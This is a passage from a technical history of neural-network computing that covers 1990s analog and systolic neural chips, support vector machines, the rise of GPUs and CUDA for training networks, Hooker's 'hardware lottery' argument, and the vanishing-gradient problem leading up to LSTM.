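Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, here a quarter of them in one layer, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one unit. Karpathy found that replacing the old activation function with ReLUs made little difference by itself.

The rerun separates the effects of faster hardware, better techniques and more data. A faster machine running the same recipe on the same data finishes sooner but makes about as many mistakes. Better techniques removed 60% of the errors, and Karpathy estimated that they would have lengthened the 1989 training from three days to almost twelve, which would still have been practical for the group. Seven times as much data removed a third of the errors. Karpathy noted that the extra data does not slow the finished network when it reads a digit. Training on it in 1989 would have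 taken about three months on the Sun, however, because 100 passes over 50,000 digits is 30 times as many presentations as the original training used.

So for a network of this size, missing techniques seem to have limited accuracy more than missing data did, and computing speed hardly mattered. The result probably overstates the benefit of the techniques, because Karpathy measured every variant on the same test digits while deciding what to try next. MNIST digits are also neater than the ones from Buffalo, where bad cutting and wrong labels caused most of the mistakes and no training method could have removed them. He may have understated the value of data too, since LeNet-1, a Bell Labs network of about 2,600 weights, got only 1.7% of MNIST digits wrong in the 1998 comparison after training on 60,000 digits, without dropout or AdamW.

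Speed also affects which techniques people discover. Karpathy could test an idea in a few minutes. At three days a run, the 1989 group could have tried about 120 variants in a year on one machine, and each of the later techniques was accepted only after many people had tried it on many networks. Karpathy expected that any further improvement would need a larger network, and that he could not have made more progress on a 1989 computer.

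### Multiplying with currents

A neural network's multiply-adds can run in parallel, so around 1990 many engineers concluded that networks should have their own chips. In a post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, Reetuparna Das of the University of Michigan lists about twenty machines from the period, built in the United States, Japan and several European countries.

Some of the chips were analog and used the physical behavior of their circuits to do arithmetic. A synapse on such a chip is a device whose conductance, the ease with which current flows through it, represents a weight, while a voltage represents the input. The current through the device is the conductance times the voltage, so it represents the weight times the input. When many synapses feed one wire, their currents add up. For example, conductances of 2 and 1 and voltages of 0.5 and 1 produce a current of 2 × 0.5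 + 1 × 1 = 2. A grid with one wire for each unit and one voltage line for each input computes the whole product Wx at once, in the time the currents take to settle. Rosenblatt's motor-driven potentiometers and Widrow's memistors had worked on much the same principle, with one component for each weight.

In 1989 Intel announced the best-known analog chip, the 80170 or ETANN (Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network), which had 64 neurons and 10,240 synapses. According to the Computer History Museum, the project goes back to a recruiting trip to Caltech in the winter of 1987–88, when Carver Mead talked to two Intel employees about neural networks, and one of them spent the flight home thinking about how to build them out of flash memory. The ETANN stored each weight as electric charge on an insulated piece of a transistor, where it stayed even with the power off. Misra and Saha (2010),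 in *Artificial neural networks in hardware*, give its speed as two billion connections a second and its accuracy as about four bits, enough for only about 16 distinct levels.

The ETANN could not train itself, so a PC ran the examples through the chip, worked out the weight changes and adjusted the charges. Training this way compensated for the flaws of that particular chip, but the resulting weights would not necessarily suit another one.

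Bell Labs built its own analog chip, ANNA, for the digit readers. Its 4,096 synapses stored 6-bit weights as charges on capacitors. The charges leaked, so they had to be refreshed constantly. Unit outputs had 3 bits. The chip's inputs and outputs were digital, so it could work alongside ordinary processors. It also suited convolutions, because it could shift the pixels it already held as a kernel moved along an image and load only the new ones. Säckinger, Boser and colleagues (1992), in *Application of the ANNA neural network chip to high-speed character recognition*, ran a digit reader with 136,000 connections on it at 1,000 characters a second, with about the same 5% error rate as a full-precision simulation.

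### Passing numbers from processor to processor

Digital designs multiplied in the usual way and gained speed by having many multipliers. As on today's chips, it was hard to read memory fast enough to keep them all supplied with numbers. A systolic array eases this problem by passing each number along a grid of processors, so that many processors can use a number that was read from memory only once. The name compares the regular movement of data through the grid to the pumping of a heart.

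In an example layer of two units, the first unit has weights 1 and 2, the second has weights 3 and 4, and the inputs are 5 and 6. Four processors hold one weight each. The inputs travel from the first unit's processors to the second unit's, while each unit's partial sum travels from its first processor to its second.

| Beat | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | | | |
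| 2 | | 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 | 3 × 5 = 15 | |
| 3 | | | | 15 + 4 × 6 = 39 |

The results, 17 and 39, are the two weighted sums. When more examples follow, each one beat behind the last, they fill the blanks, and all four processors then work on every beat. Pomerleau's group had used Warp in a similar way.

MANTRA I, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, was a grid of this kind with up to 40 × 40 processors. Each processed its numbers one bit at a time, which kept it small. Siemens built SYNAPSE-1 around its MA-16 chip, which multiplied 4 × 4 blocks of 16-bit numbers and stored the running sums in 48 bits.

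Each CNAPS chip, from the American company Adaptive Solutions, had 64 simple processors that carried out the same instruction simultaneously, each on data in its own 4 kilobytes of memory. To run a layer, a program could give each processor the weights of one unit and broadcast the inputs one at a time, producing 64 weighted sums after the last input. A chip's memory could hold about 130,000 16-bit weights, a little over half of the yardstick network's 238,200.

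### Why the chips failed

These machines had almost no lasting customers. The Computer History Museum mentions few uses of the ETANN besides an attempt to guide a missile. When the columnist John C. Dvorak visited its developers for *PC Magazine*, one told him, "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing." The Chip Letter reprints the remark in *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip*.

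Low precision did the most damage to the analog chips, because it mattered far more in training than in use. Misra and Saha cite a statistical study that found 16 bits enough for backpropagation in a two-layer network and 12 bits probably the minimum. Training needs this precision because gradient descent makes small changes to the weights. A 6-bit weight covering the range from −2.5 to 2.5 can only take values about 0.08 apart. In the nine-weight network used earlier to illustrate the backward pass, every change to the second hidden unit's weights was smaller than 0.03. All of these changes would have rounded to zero, and the unit would have learned nothing from that example.

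Even a finished network lost more performance on a chip than its error rate suggests. In *A Neurocomputer Board Based on the ANNA Neural Network Chip*, Sackinger, Boser and Jackel measured 4.9% error for their digit reader at full precision and 5.3% on ANNA, and retraining brought the error back to 4.9%. But the machine also had to reject more digits, which a customer would have had to pay people to read. To get 99% of the remaining digits right, it had to reject 9.1% of digits at full precision and 13.5% on ANNA, and retraining only lowered this to 11.5%.

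A fast chip also speeds up only its own part of a job. In 1989 the Bell Labs group ran its trained network on a commercial signal-processing chip, which could classify more than 30 digits a second. The complete system, from camera to answer, processed only 10 to 12, because scaling the digits to a standard size took most of the time. Even if the network had taken no time, the system would have processed only about 17 digits a second. Sackinger and colleagues found their ANNA board 10 to 100 times as fast as the signal processor alone, but the rate at which data reached the chip limited its speed.

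Training on parallel machines had another drawback. To keep all the processors busy, designers preferred to hold the weights fixed while the machine processed many examples, but the zip-code group had found that updating the weights after each digit produced a good network in far fewer passes through the data. A parallel machine could therefore process more connections per second than a workstation and still take longer to train a network. Misra and Saha describe a test in which Paolo Ienne and colleagues ran a small neural-network problem on two commercial neurocomputers. Most of the training times were longer than on an ordinary workstation or only moderately shorter.

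The ANNA chip was also harder to program than a workstation. Its board came with ready-made functions for convolution, character recognition and testing. For anything else, a user had to write instructions for the chip in a special assembly language and, for full speed, also program the signal processor that fed it. On a workstation, a researcher could try a new activation function by changing one line of a program.

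The small market made all of this worse, because designing a chip costs about the same whether a company sells a hundred or a million. The price of each neural chip had to cover a large share of its development cost, while Intel could spread the cost of an ordinary processor over millions of PCs. The remaining customers had unusual needs. Misra and Saha list CNAPS boards that filtered collision data for a particle-physics experiment, as well as chips for traffic monitoring and simple speech recognition.

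Meanwhile ordinary processors kept improving. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that this progress made exotic chips "quickly obsolete", and Microsoft researchers said much the same of dedicated hardware in 2005. The group's own training speeds support this. The Sun trained the zip-code network at a little over 0.1 million multiply-adds a second, and nine years later a single processor trained LeNet-5 at between two and seven million, roughly 20 to 60 times as fast. At that pace, workstations would catch up with a machine ten times as fast in five to seven years, and its makers needed some of that time to design and sell it.

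This explanation fits the digital machines better than the ETANN. The ETANN's two billion connections a second was still several hundred times the rate at which that 1998 processor trained LeNet-5. The comparison is between four-bit recognition and full-precision training, but the gap is too large to call the ETANN slow. It failed because few people had a trained network they needed to run that fast, and because it did not help train one.

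### Support vector machines

Some of the strongest competition for neural networks came from inside Bell Labs, where Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik developed the support vector machine. They wrote *Learning Algorithms for Classification* with LeCun, Jackel and others, comparing digit-recognition methods by accuracy, training time, recognition time and memory.

A support vector machine separates two classes with a single weighted sum, like the perceptron, but it has a better rule for choosing the weights. Rosenblatt's rule stops at the first setting that classifies every training example correctly. The support vector machine uses the setting with the widest margin, the distance g in the proof of the perceptron convergence theorem. Only the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, determine where it lies.

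By itself this would still fail on XOR. One remedy is to add products of the inputs, since a weighted sum that includes x₁x₂ can compute XOR, but the number of products explodes. An image of 256 pixels has about 183 million different products of four pixels. Bernhard Boser, who had worked on both the zip-code network and ANNA, saw with his colleagues that a program never has to compute them. For two inputs,

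(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²

The right-hand side compares two examples, x and z, by all their products of two inputs. The left-hand side gives the same number by multiplying each input of x by the matching input of z, adding up the results and squaring the sum. Raising the sum to the fourth power instead covers all 183 million products of four inputs, and takes only 256 multiplications and two squarings. The trained machine compares a new image with each support vector in this way and takes a weighted sum of the results.

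Finding the widest margin is a problem with a single minimum, so the answer does not depend on random starting weights. There is also no learning rate to tune, which made the method much easier to use. Training amounts to comparing every pair of examples. For the 7,291 zip-code digits that means about 27 million pairs, a reasonable job for a workstation of the 1990s. For a million examples it would be half a trillion. The method therefore suited the datasets that most researchers had, and its computing demands would have become a serious problem only with datasets that hardly anyone had.

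The support vector machine reached 1.4% error on MNIST, and refined versions reached 0.8%. LeNet-5 also reached 0.8% when its training set included artificially distorted digits, and a combination of three smaller networks reached 0.7%. LeCun and colleagues called the support vector machine's accuracy remarkable because it had no built-in knowledge of images and would have done equally well if the pixels of every image had been shuffled in the same way. But the standard version needed about 14 million multiply-adds to read a digit, compared with around 400,000 for LeNet-5. A condensed version needed 650,000 and had 1.1% error.

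Because the methods were so close in accuracy, someone with a few thousand examples and an ordinary computer had little reason to choose a neural network, which took days and a good deal of experience to train. LeCun's group predicted that neural networks would gain an advantage as datasets grew, since they ran faster and needed less memory than methods that store examples. But labelled data remained expensive, and convolutional networks did poorly on images larger and more complicated than digits. Adding layers did not easily solve this, because the vanishing gradient left the lowest layers with almost no error signal.

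In *The Oral History of AI*, from the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, LeCun remembers the years that followed as a "black period" in which other researchers mocked neural networks. He stopped working on them in 1996, the year the banks installed his cheque reader, and resumed in 2002.

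## How game graphics cards became matrix processors, 1999–2007

While neural networks were out of favour, several companies competed to sell faster 3D graphics cards to PC gamers. Drawing a 3D scene takes much the same arithmetic as computing a layer of a neural network, and by 2004 researchers had learned to run networks on these cards by expressing the calculations as drawing operations.

### What it takes to draw a frame

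A 3D game stores surfaces as triangles. Each corner of a triangle, called a vertex, has a position made up of three numbers. For every frame, the computer works out where each vertex appears on the screen from the player's current viewpoint by multiplying its position by a 4 × 4 table of numbers. The position gets a fourth entry, always 1, so that the table can shift a point as well as turn it, much as a bias shifts a unit's sum. For example, applying the row (1, 0, 0, 3) to a vertex at (2, 1, 5) gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 5, which moves the vertex three units to the right.

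The whole multiplication takes 16 multiply-adds and is the same calculation as a network layer with four inputs, four units and no activation function. All the vertices of an object use the same table, so transforming the object means multiplying one small matrix by a long one, as a layer does when it processes a batch of examples.

The card next finds the pixels that each triangle covers, a step called rasterization. It also spreads the values at the corners across the pixels in between. If one corner has the value 0 and another has 10, a pixel halfway between them gets 5. Finally it colours each pixel. Typically it looks up a colour in a texture (an image stored in the card's memory, such as a picture of a brick wall) and multiplies that colour by the brightness of the light. A colour has red, green and blue parts and usually a fourth number for transparency, so the hardware handles numbers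 in groups of four.

A high-definition screen has more than two million pixels, and the computer has to redraw most of them at least 30 times a second (Jon Peddie, *How Did We Ever Live without GPUs?*, 2017). That comes to over 60 million pixels a second, or three billion operations a second at 50 operations per pixel. But the colour of one pixel doesn't depend on the colours of its neighbours, so a chip can work on many pixels at once and in any order. One pixel can also be slow to compute, as long as the whole frame is ready on time. Designers can therefore leave out much of the circuitry that an ordinary processor uses to run a single sequence of instructions quickly, and fill the space with simple arithmetic units.

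Those units need a lot of data, because every pixel may read several values from textures that are too large to keep on the chip. Graphics cards therefore have unusually fast memory. Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer (2008) reported in *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors* that GPUs of that time typically had more than ten times the memory bandwidth of ordinary processors. Slow access to weights had held back Warp in the 1980s and limited the neural chips of the 1990s. Sales to game players paid for the faster memory that reduced this problem.

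### From fixed circuits to small programs

On 31 August 1999 Nvidia announced the GeForce 256 and called it the world's first graphics processing unit. CNNfn's *nVidia readies for battle* (1999) reported that the company hoped to draw some attention away from new game consoles, with the Sega Dreamcast due in American shops nine days later. Jen-Hsun Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, predicted "a profound impact on the future of storytelling".

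In *Famous Graphics Chips* (2021), Peddie traces the term GPU back to at least the 1980s. With consumer cards before the GeForce 256, the PC's main processor had to transform and light the vertices, and only expensive cards for engineers had separate hardware for the job. The GeForce 256 did it on the same chip that coloured the pixels. Its four pixel pipelines ran at 120 MHz, so it could fill 480 million pixels a second.

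But its circuits were fixed. A game could supply the numbers, such as the 4 × 4 table, but could not change the operations. Over the next seven years, chip makers replaced more and more of the fixed circuits with processors that ran shaders, small programs that games supplied. A vertex shader runs once for every vertex and a pixel shader once for every pixel. The table below follows *NVIDIA Tesla* (2008), an account by the Nvidia engineers Lindholm, Nickolls and two colleagues.

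| Year | Hardware | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | GeForce 256 | Transforms and lights vertices on the graphics chip, with fixed circuits |
| 2001 | GeForce 3 | Runs vertex shaders |
| 2002 | Radeon 9700, from Nvidia's rival ATI | Runs pixel shaders with 24-bit floating-point numbers |
| 2003 | GeForce FX | Runs pixel shaders with 32-bit floating-point numbers |
| 2005 | Xbox 360 game console | Uses the same processors for vertices and pixels |
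| 2006 | GeForce 8800 | Has 128 identical processors, which also run ordinary C programs |

The floating-point pixels of 2002 mattered most for neural networks. The pixel circuits of the GeForce 256 worked with whole numbers. Eight bits per colour component give 256 levels, which is enough for most pictures but far too coarse for training, as were the 6-bit weights of Bell Labs' ANNA chip.

### Games paid for the chips

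According to Nvidia's timeline, the company shipped its ten millionth graphics processor in May 1999, before it released the GeForce 256. The new chip was cheap for its transistor count. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce 256 celebrates its 25th birthday* compares it with a Pentium III of the same year. The GeForce had 17 million transistors and cost $199 at launch, while the Pentium had 9.5 million and cost $496.

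Large sales also let Nvidia spread the cost of designing its chips over many units, which the makers of neural chips could never do. In the year to January 2007, its desktop GPUs alone brought in $1.24 billion, according to StatementDog's earnings call transcript, *輝達 (NVDA) 2007 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Nvidia's *FY2008 Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2008) shows that it spent $357 million on research and development in fiscal 2006, $554 million in 2007 and $692 million in 2008. Two-thirds of its 4,985 employees worked in research and development.

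Scientists could buy graphics hardware at the prices gamers paid. Buck's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Stream computing on graphics hardware* (2006), gave the peak speed of a then-current graphics processor as more than 60 billion FLOP/s, for a few hundred dollars. Game consoles were also inexpensive. Gauntt's *Survey of Implementation and Visualization of Neural Networks* describes a cluster of 64 PlayStation 2 consoles that the University of Illinois built for $15,000, or $39 for each billion FLOP/s, compared with an estimated $312 for Pentium 4 processors.

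### Multiplying matrices by drawing a rectangle

Before 2006, programmers could reach a graphics chip only through commands for drawing, so to multiply two matrices they had to describe the multiplication as a picture. In a four-page paper, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung of Soongsil University in Seoul explained how to do this for a neural network, using a method from the programmer Ádám Moravánszky.

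The two-unit layer from the earlier systolic array example has weights 1 and 2 for the first unit and 3 and 4 for the second. To run it on two examples, (5, 6) and (7, 8), the program stores the weights as a texture of 2 × 2 pixels, with one row for each unit. It stores the examples as a second texture, with one column for each example, and the graphics card handles both textures as small images.

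The program then tells the card to draw a rectangle two pixels wide and two high. The vertex shader attaches two numbers to each corner, a row number in the weight texture and a column number in the example texture. The upper left corner gets the first row and first column, the upper right corner gets the first row and last column, and so on. Rasterization spreads these numbers across the rectangle as it would spread a brick pattern across a wall, so each pixel receives the row and column that match its position. The pixel shader reads that row and column, multiplies them pair by pair, adds up the products and writes the sum as the pixel's "colour".

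| Pixel | What the pixel shader computes | "Colour" |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 | 17 |
| Upper right | 1 × 7 + 2 × 8 | 23 |
| Lower left | 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 | 39 |
| Lower right | 3 × 7 + 4 × 8 | 53 |

The four colours are the weighted sums of both units for both examples. A layer of 300 units with 100 examples would need a rectangle 100 pixels wide and 300 high.

Real shaders could not read a long row and column in one pass, so the program drew the rectangle several times and added up the partial results. The number of passes depended on the card. The program then drew one more rectangle to add the biases and apply the sigmoid. It kept the result in the card's memory as a texture, which served as the input to the next layer.

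### Finding text in pictures, 2004

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used this method to find text in images. Their network had 30 units in each hidden layer and used grey values from an 11 × 11 window around each pixel to decide whether that pixel belonged to text. Running it over a whole image took a long time because it had to process a window for every pixel.

They collected many windows into one large texture and processed them together on a Radeon 9700 Pro. The table gives the times in seconds.

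| | Making textures | Matrix multiplication | Sigmoid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radeon 9700 Pro | 0.469 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.530 |
| Ordinary processor | | | | 11.743 |

The graphics card was about 22 times as fast, and its output was almost the same. Preparing the textures took 88% of its time and the network's arithmetic took only 0.061 seconds, so faster preparation would have increased the speedup further.

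Oh and Jung used the card to run a network they had already trained, and their paper doesn't describe any way to train one on the card. It also doesn't identify the processor they compared the card with, or describe how carefully they had written the program for it. This matters because a poor program on the ordinary processor makes the card look faster. One group in Gauntt's survey reported a 200-fold speed-up for a multilayer perceptron, but Gauntt warns that nobody knows whether the program on the ordinary processor was any good. Another researcher, who used a well-tuned library on the ordinary processor, found the graphics card only about twice as fast.

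### Training on a graphics card, 2005

Dave Steinkraus and Patrice Simard of Microsoft Research and Ian Buck, who wrote the Stanford thesis, took on the harder job of training. Training a handwriting recogniser took Microsoft from one week to three or more, depending on the language. One of the three had worked on several failed attempts to speed up machine learning with analog chips and other special hardware, and they wrote that such projects typically end "in disaster". A graphics card seemed safer because it cost $200 to $500, was already in every PC, and ran programs that would also work on the next generation of cards.

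Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST. About twenty shaders did the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates. The updates suited the hardware because each weight's change depends only on one unit's error signal and the output of the unit below. The program could therefore compute the changes by drawing a rectangle with one number for each weight.

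Weighted sums were more awkward. A pixel shader can only set the value of its own pixel, so it can't keep a running total across pixels. The group's shaders multiplied the numbers in groups of four, one group for each pixel, and then drew smaller and smaller pictures that added the partial sums. A unit with 784 inputs has 196 partial sums, so if each drawing added neighbouring pairs, the program would need eight more drawings to get down to one number.

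The table compares training speeds. The first speed column is for the group's own program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, and the other columns give speeds as multiples of that one.

| Hidden units | Pentium 4, images per second | Pentium 4 with Intel's library | GeForce 6800 Ultra | Radeon X800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 2.1× | 1.3× | 2.1× |
| 600 | 165 | 2.2× | 2.3× | 5.9× |
| 1,000 | 89 | 2.2× | 3.3× | 7.0× |

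The Radeon turned out to be useless for training, because its networks made about twice as many errors as those trained on the Pentium. The card calculated with 24-bit numbers, which use 16 bits for the digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring values are about 0.000015 apart, so a change of 0.000005 to a weight in that range rounds to nothing. A thousand such changes in a row should move the weight by 0.005, but they leave it where it was. The GeForce used 32-bit numbers and matched the Pentium's accuracy. This result suggests that the earlier estimate that 16 bits would be enough was optimistic.

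For running a finished network, 24 bits were plenty. The Radeon gave the same answers as the Pentium up to 3.4 times as fast.

So in training, the GeForce was 3.3 times as fast as the Pentium, and only on the largest network. Intel's library of tuned matrix routines made the same Pentium 2.2 times as fast, which reduces the GeForce's advantage to 1.5 times. On the smallest network, the Pentium with the library was faster than the GeForce.

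The group blamed part of this on the bus, the connection between the PC's main processor and the card. It carried a gigabyte a second towards the card but very little in the other direction. The weights of a network with 1,000 hidden units take up about 3 megabytes, so sending them to the card for every image would have taken about as long as the training. Steinkraus and colleagues therefore kept the weights on the card for the whole run and sent only images, in groups of 1,000. They estimated that a network needed at least 300 hidden units to give the card enough arithmetic for each number it received.

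The volume of data can't have been the main obstacle, though. The GeForce trained the largest network at about 290 images a second, which is less than a megabyte of data, a thousandth of what the bus could carry in that time. A more likely problem is that the program updated the weights after every image, as the Bell Labs group had recommended. It therefore had to start about twenty shaders for each image, whatever the network's size, and multiply a matrix by one column at a time. Oh and Jung could process a whole texture full of windows at once because their weights never changed. At 290 images a second, the card did about 1.4 billion FLOP/s, a few per cent of the peak speed given in Buck's thesis. Steinkraus and colleagues admitted that they were far below the advertised speeds, and complained that neither Nvidia nor ATI had published enough about their chips' caches to let them do better.

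They were optimistic anyway, because the latest generation of cards had doubled their program's speed. Ordinary processors were improving more slowly, so they expected the gap to widen.

### Brook, the GeForce 8 and CUDA

To run a calculation on a graphics chip, scientists had to express it as drawing rectangles, and many would not learn to do this. Buck and Purcell wrote in *A Toolkit for Computation on GPUs* that by 2004 researchers had published more than a dozen papers on non-graphics uses of the chips, but that each author also had to be an expert in graphics programming.

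Buck and his colleagues at Stanford wrote Brook to remove this obstacle. It extended the programming language C so that a programmer could write a function and apply it to every element of a long list. Brook's compiler turned the lists into textures and the function into shaders. In *Brook for GPUs* (2004), Buck, Foley and colleagues tested it on five applications, including multiplying a matrix by a vector. Brook programs ran about as fast as hand-written graphics code, and up to seven times as fast as versions for an ordinary processor. But Brook could do only what shaders could do. Gauntt describes a researcher who wrote three kinds of neural network in Brook and found one much slower than on an ordinary processor, partly because Brook had no way to make certain updates to a texture.

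The hardware changed because of games. Graphics chips had separate processors for vertices and pixels, with about three pixel processors for every vertex processor. Scenes with a few large triangles left the vertex processors almost idle, while scenes with many tiny triangles left the pixel processors idle. Nvidia's engineers built one kind of processor that could run either kind of shader, so the chip could divide the work to suit each scene. Lindholm and colleagues write that the generality this required made a new kind of parallel computing possible.

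The result was the GeForce 8800, released in November 2006. The GTX version had 128 processors, each able to do one multiply-add, or two floating-point operations, per tick. At 1.35 billion ticks a second, together they could do about 346 billion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). The processors were arranged in 16 groups of eight, and each group shared 16 kilobytes of fast memory. A group could keep up to 768 threads going, each a separate run of the same small program, and could switch to another batch of threads when one batch was waiting for data.

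CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming these chips in C, came out with the GeForce 8800, and the first public version of its compiler followed in 2007. To multiply two matrices, a programmer writes an ordinary C function that computes one entry of the product and tells the chip to run it once for every entry, with no need for textures or a rectangle. Threads in the same group can also exchange numbers through the shared memory, so a program can add up partial sums without drawing a series of pictures.

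Eric Tramel wrote such a program for a multilayer perceptron as a master's student in 2007 and 2008. His *CUDA Perceptron in 2008* reproduces the code, in which each of 64 threads multiplies one input by one weight. The threads then add the products in pairs through the shared memory, reducing 64 numbers to one in six steps. His notes in the code describe a deadlock, in which some threads waited forever for others that never arrived.

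Nvidia also worked to create demand for CUDA. Peddie, who calls CUDA a big bet, says the company helped hundreds of universities to offer classes in it. The market for scientific computing was still tiny, and most people who bought Nvidia's cards for games were paying for a feature they would never use. In its annual report for the year to January 2008, Nvidia counted its new computing products within its professional graphics business and said its GPU business consisted mainly of GeForce cards for PCs.

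### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, uses this history in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) to argue that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. An idea that doesn't suit the hardware and software looks like a failure, and people stop working on it.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks, but the field took decades to accept them. Hooker blames this largely on ordinary processors, which fetch data from memory through a single narrow channel and so handle large matrix products badly. She also blames the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited symbolic AI but made neural networks clumsy to write. In her account, deep networks succeeded because of a "hardware fluke", the discovery that chips for video games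 could train them. Hooker thinks hardware could now hold back other ideas in the same way. Capsule networks, a proposed alternative to convolutional networks, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built around matrix products.

The 2005 paper contains evidence for her view. Before choosing neural networks for their graphics card, Steinkraus and colleagues ruled out support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbour search and boosting, which combines many weak classifiers, because these methods needed too much access to memory. Accuracy played no part in that decision. Training a support vector machine on the 60,000 MNIST digits involves a table of 3.6 billion comparisons between pairs of digits. At four bytes per comparison, the table would fill more than 14 gigabytes, far more than any graphics card could then hold.

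But three years later, Bryan Catanzaro, Narayanan Sundaram and Kurt Keutzer at the University of California, Berkeley, trained support vector machines on a graphics card, using CUDA and a GeForce 8800 GTX that cost $300. At each step, their method adjusted two training examples and then updated a score for every other example, which needed only two rows of the big table. Because the updates were independent, the program gave each example its own thread. It also kept as many recent rows as would fit in the card's memory for reuse.

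On MNIST, training took 8 minutes instead of 4.7 hours with LIBSVM, a standard program running on an ordinary processor. Across six datasets the card was 9 to 35 times as fast. Using the trained machine was even easier to speed up, because Catanzaro and colleagues could rewrite the comparisons as a matrix multiplication. For the common Gaussian version, this takes one line of algebra:

‖x − z‖² = x·x + z·z − 2(x·z)

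The last term, worked out for many new examples x and many support vectors z at once, is a matrix product.

When the Berkeley group rewrote the part that classifies new examples for an ordinary processor, their version ran 3 to 28 times as fast as LIBSVM's, so LIBSVM was a weak baseline. They compared training only with LIBSVM, so the card's true advantage there was probably smaller than the measured 9 to 35 times. Still, by 2008 support vector machines had gained at least as much from the GeForce 8800 as neural networks had from the GeForce 6800.

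Fitting the hardware did not decide the contest, or support vector machines, already the more popular method, should have stayed in front. Their weakness was how quickly their computing needs grew with the size of the dataset. The largest dataset in the Berkeley tests had 9.4 times as many examples as MNIST and needed 6.6 times as many steps, each of which updated every example, so the number of updates rose about 62-fold. For a neural network, one pass through 9.4 times as many examples takes 9.4 times as long. The comparison is rough because the two datasets are unrelated, but it fits the prediction of LeCun's group that larger datasets would favour neural networks. Faster chips make larger datasets practical, which helps the method whose computing needs grow more slowly. Hardware still affected the outcome, but its effect depended on a real difference between the methods and had less to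 do with luck.

Hooker's history also needs some corrections. She writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors, but LeNet-5 had several layers of weights and trained on one in two to three days. It would be fairer to say that large networks were out of reach. The word "fluke" suits the Radeon 9700, whose designers were thinking about games, but it fits the GeForce 8800 less well. Nvidia's engineers designed that chip's computing features alongside CUDA, and added instructions for reading and writing memory because C programs needed them. By then Buck had moved from Stanford to Nvidia, where he led the work on CUDA.

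*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), an essay on language research, argues that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing software for chips that don't exist yet and so creating a market for them. Brook is a good example.

More recent writers mostly accept the idea of the hardware lottery and worry about which research it will disadvantage next. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) repeats Hooker's view that parallel hardware was key to the revival of deep learning, and adds that incentives and luck can also lead a field to adopt poor goals. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that graphics chips sped up progress by concentrating effort on a method that worked on them, but that today's specialised chips could lock researchers into the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, at the expense of designs that might prove better. *When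 Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) extends the idea to programming, arguing that the skills and tools companies already have will influence which kinds of AI-written software succeed.

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) puts this most bluntly, calling the transformer the ultimate winner of the GPU era. It argues that transformers turn all their computation into matrix multiplication, and that GPUs' speed at this hides how inefficiently transformers learn from examples. The paper promotes a rival design, and crediting hardware for the transformer's success helps its case. But the rival is a convolutional network that trains on the same GPUs, so the paper doesn't show that a design can work without them.

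Hooker herself says the hardest problem with her thesis is that nobody can rerun history with different chips to see which ideas would have won. Tramel's experience is about as close as one gets to a test of the hardware on its own. In 2008 he had a suitable card, CUDA and a working perceptron that ran faster than on an ordinary processor, but he gave the project up. He had no funding, nobody at his university worked on the subject, and one of his computer science professors had told him that the field was entirely dead. Looking back, he thinks the main thing missing was data, since few organisations had collected enough labelled examples to make a large network useful.

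## Deep networks on graphics cards, 2006–2011

By 2007 a researcher with CUDA and a gaming card could train a wide network quickly, but few people expected a deep one to work. According to Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, researchers had found backpropagation difficult in networks with many layers by the late 1980s, and this difficulty had become a research subject of its own by the early 1990s. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, point out that deep networks had trained successfully only if they shared most of their weights, as LeNet-5 did, or were trained in a separate stage before backpropagation.

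### How the error signal fades

At each layer, the backward pass multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of an activation function. In a chain with one unit per layer,

signal at the bottom = signal at the top × (w₁ × f′₁) × (w₂ × f′₂) × …

with one bracket for every layer the signal crosses. The slope of a sigmoid is at most 0.25, which it reaches at an output of 0.5. If every weight is 1 and every unit outputs 0.5, each layer cuts the signal to a quarter. After ten layers about a millionth of it is left.

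A weight above 4 can make up for the sigmoid's small slope, but only for some inputs, so the same weights can make the signal explode for one example and vanish for another. With a weight of 8 and a bias of −4, an input of 0.5 gives a sum of 0 and a factor of 8 × 0.25 = 2, and ten such layers multiply the signal by about a thousand. An input of 1 gives a sum of 4, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, and the factor drops to 0.14.

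When the bottom layers of a deep network stay close to their random starting weights while the top layers keep learning, the network behaves like a shallow one with randomly transformed input. This is why deep networks often did no better than shallow ones.

Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's in Munich, analysed the problem in his German-language diploma thesis of 1991. He was interested in recurrent networks, which feed their earlier outputs back in as inputs. When one processes a sequence of 100 sounds, the error signal travels back through 100 steps, as if through 100 layers with the same weights.

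### A memory cell with a weight of one

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's own cure was long short-term memory, or LSTM, which they published in full in 1997. It adds memory cells to a recurrent network. At each step,

new content = old content + gate × new input

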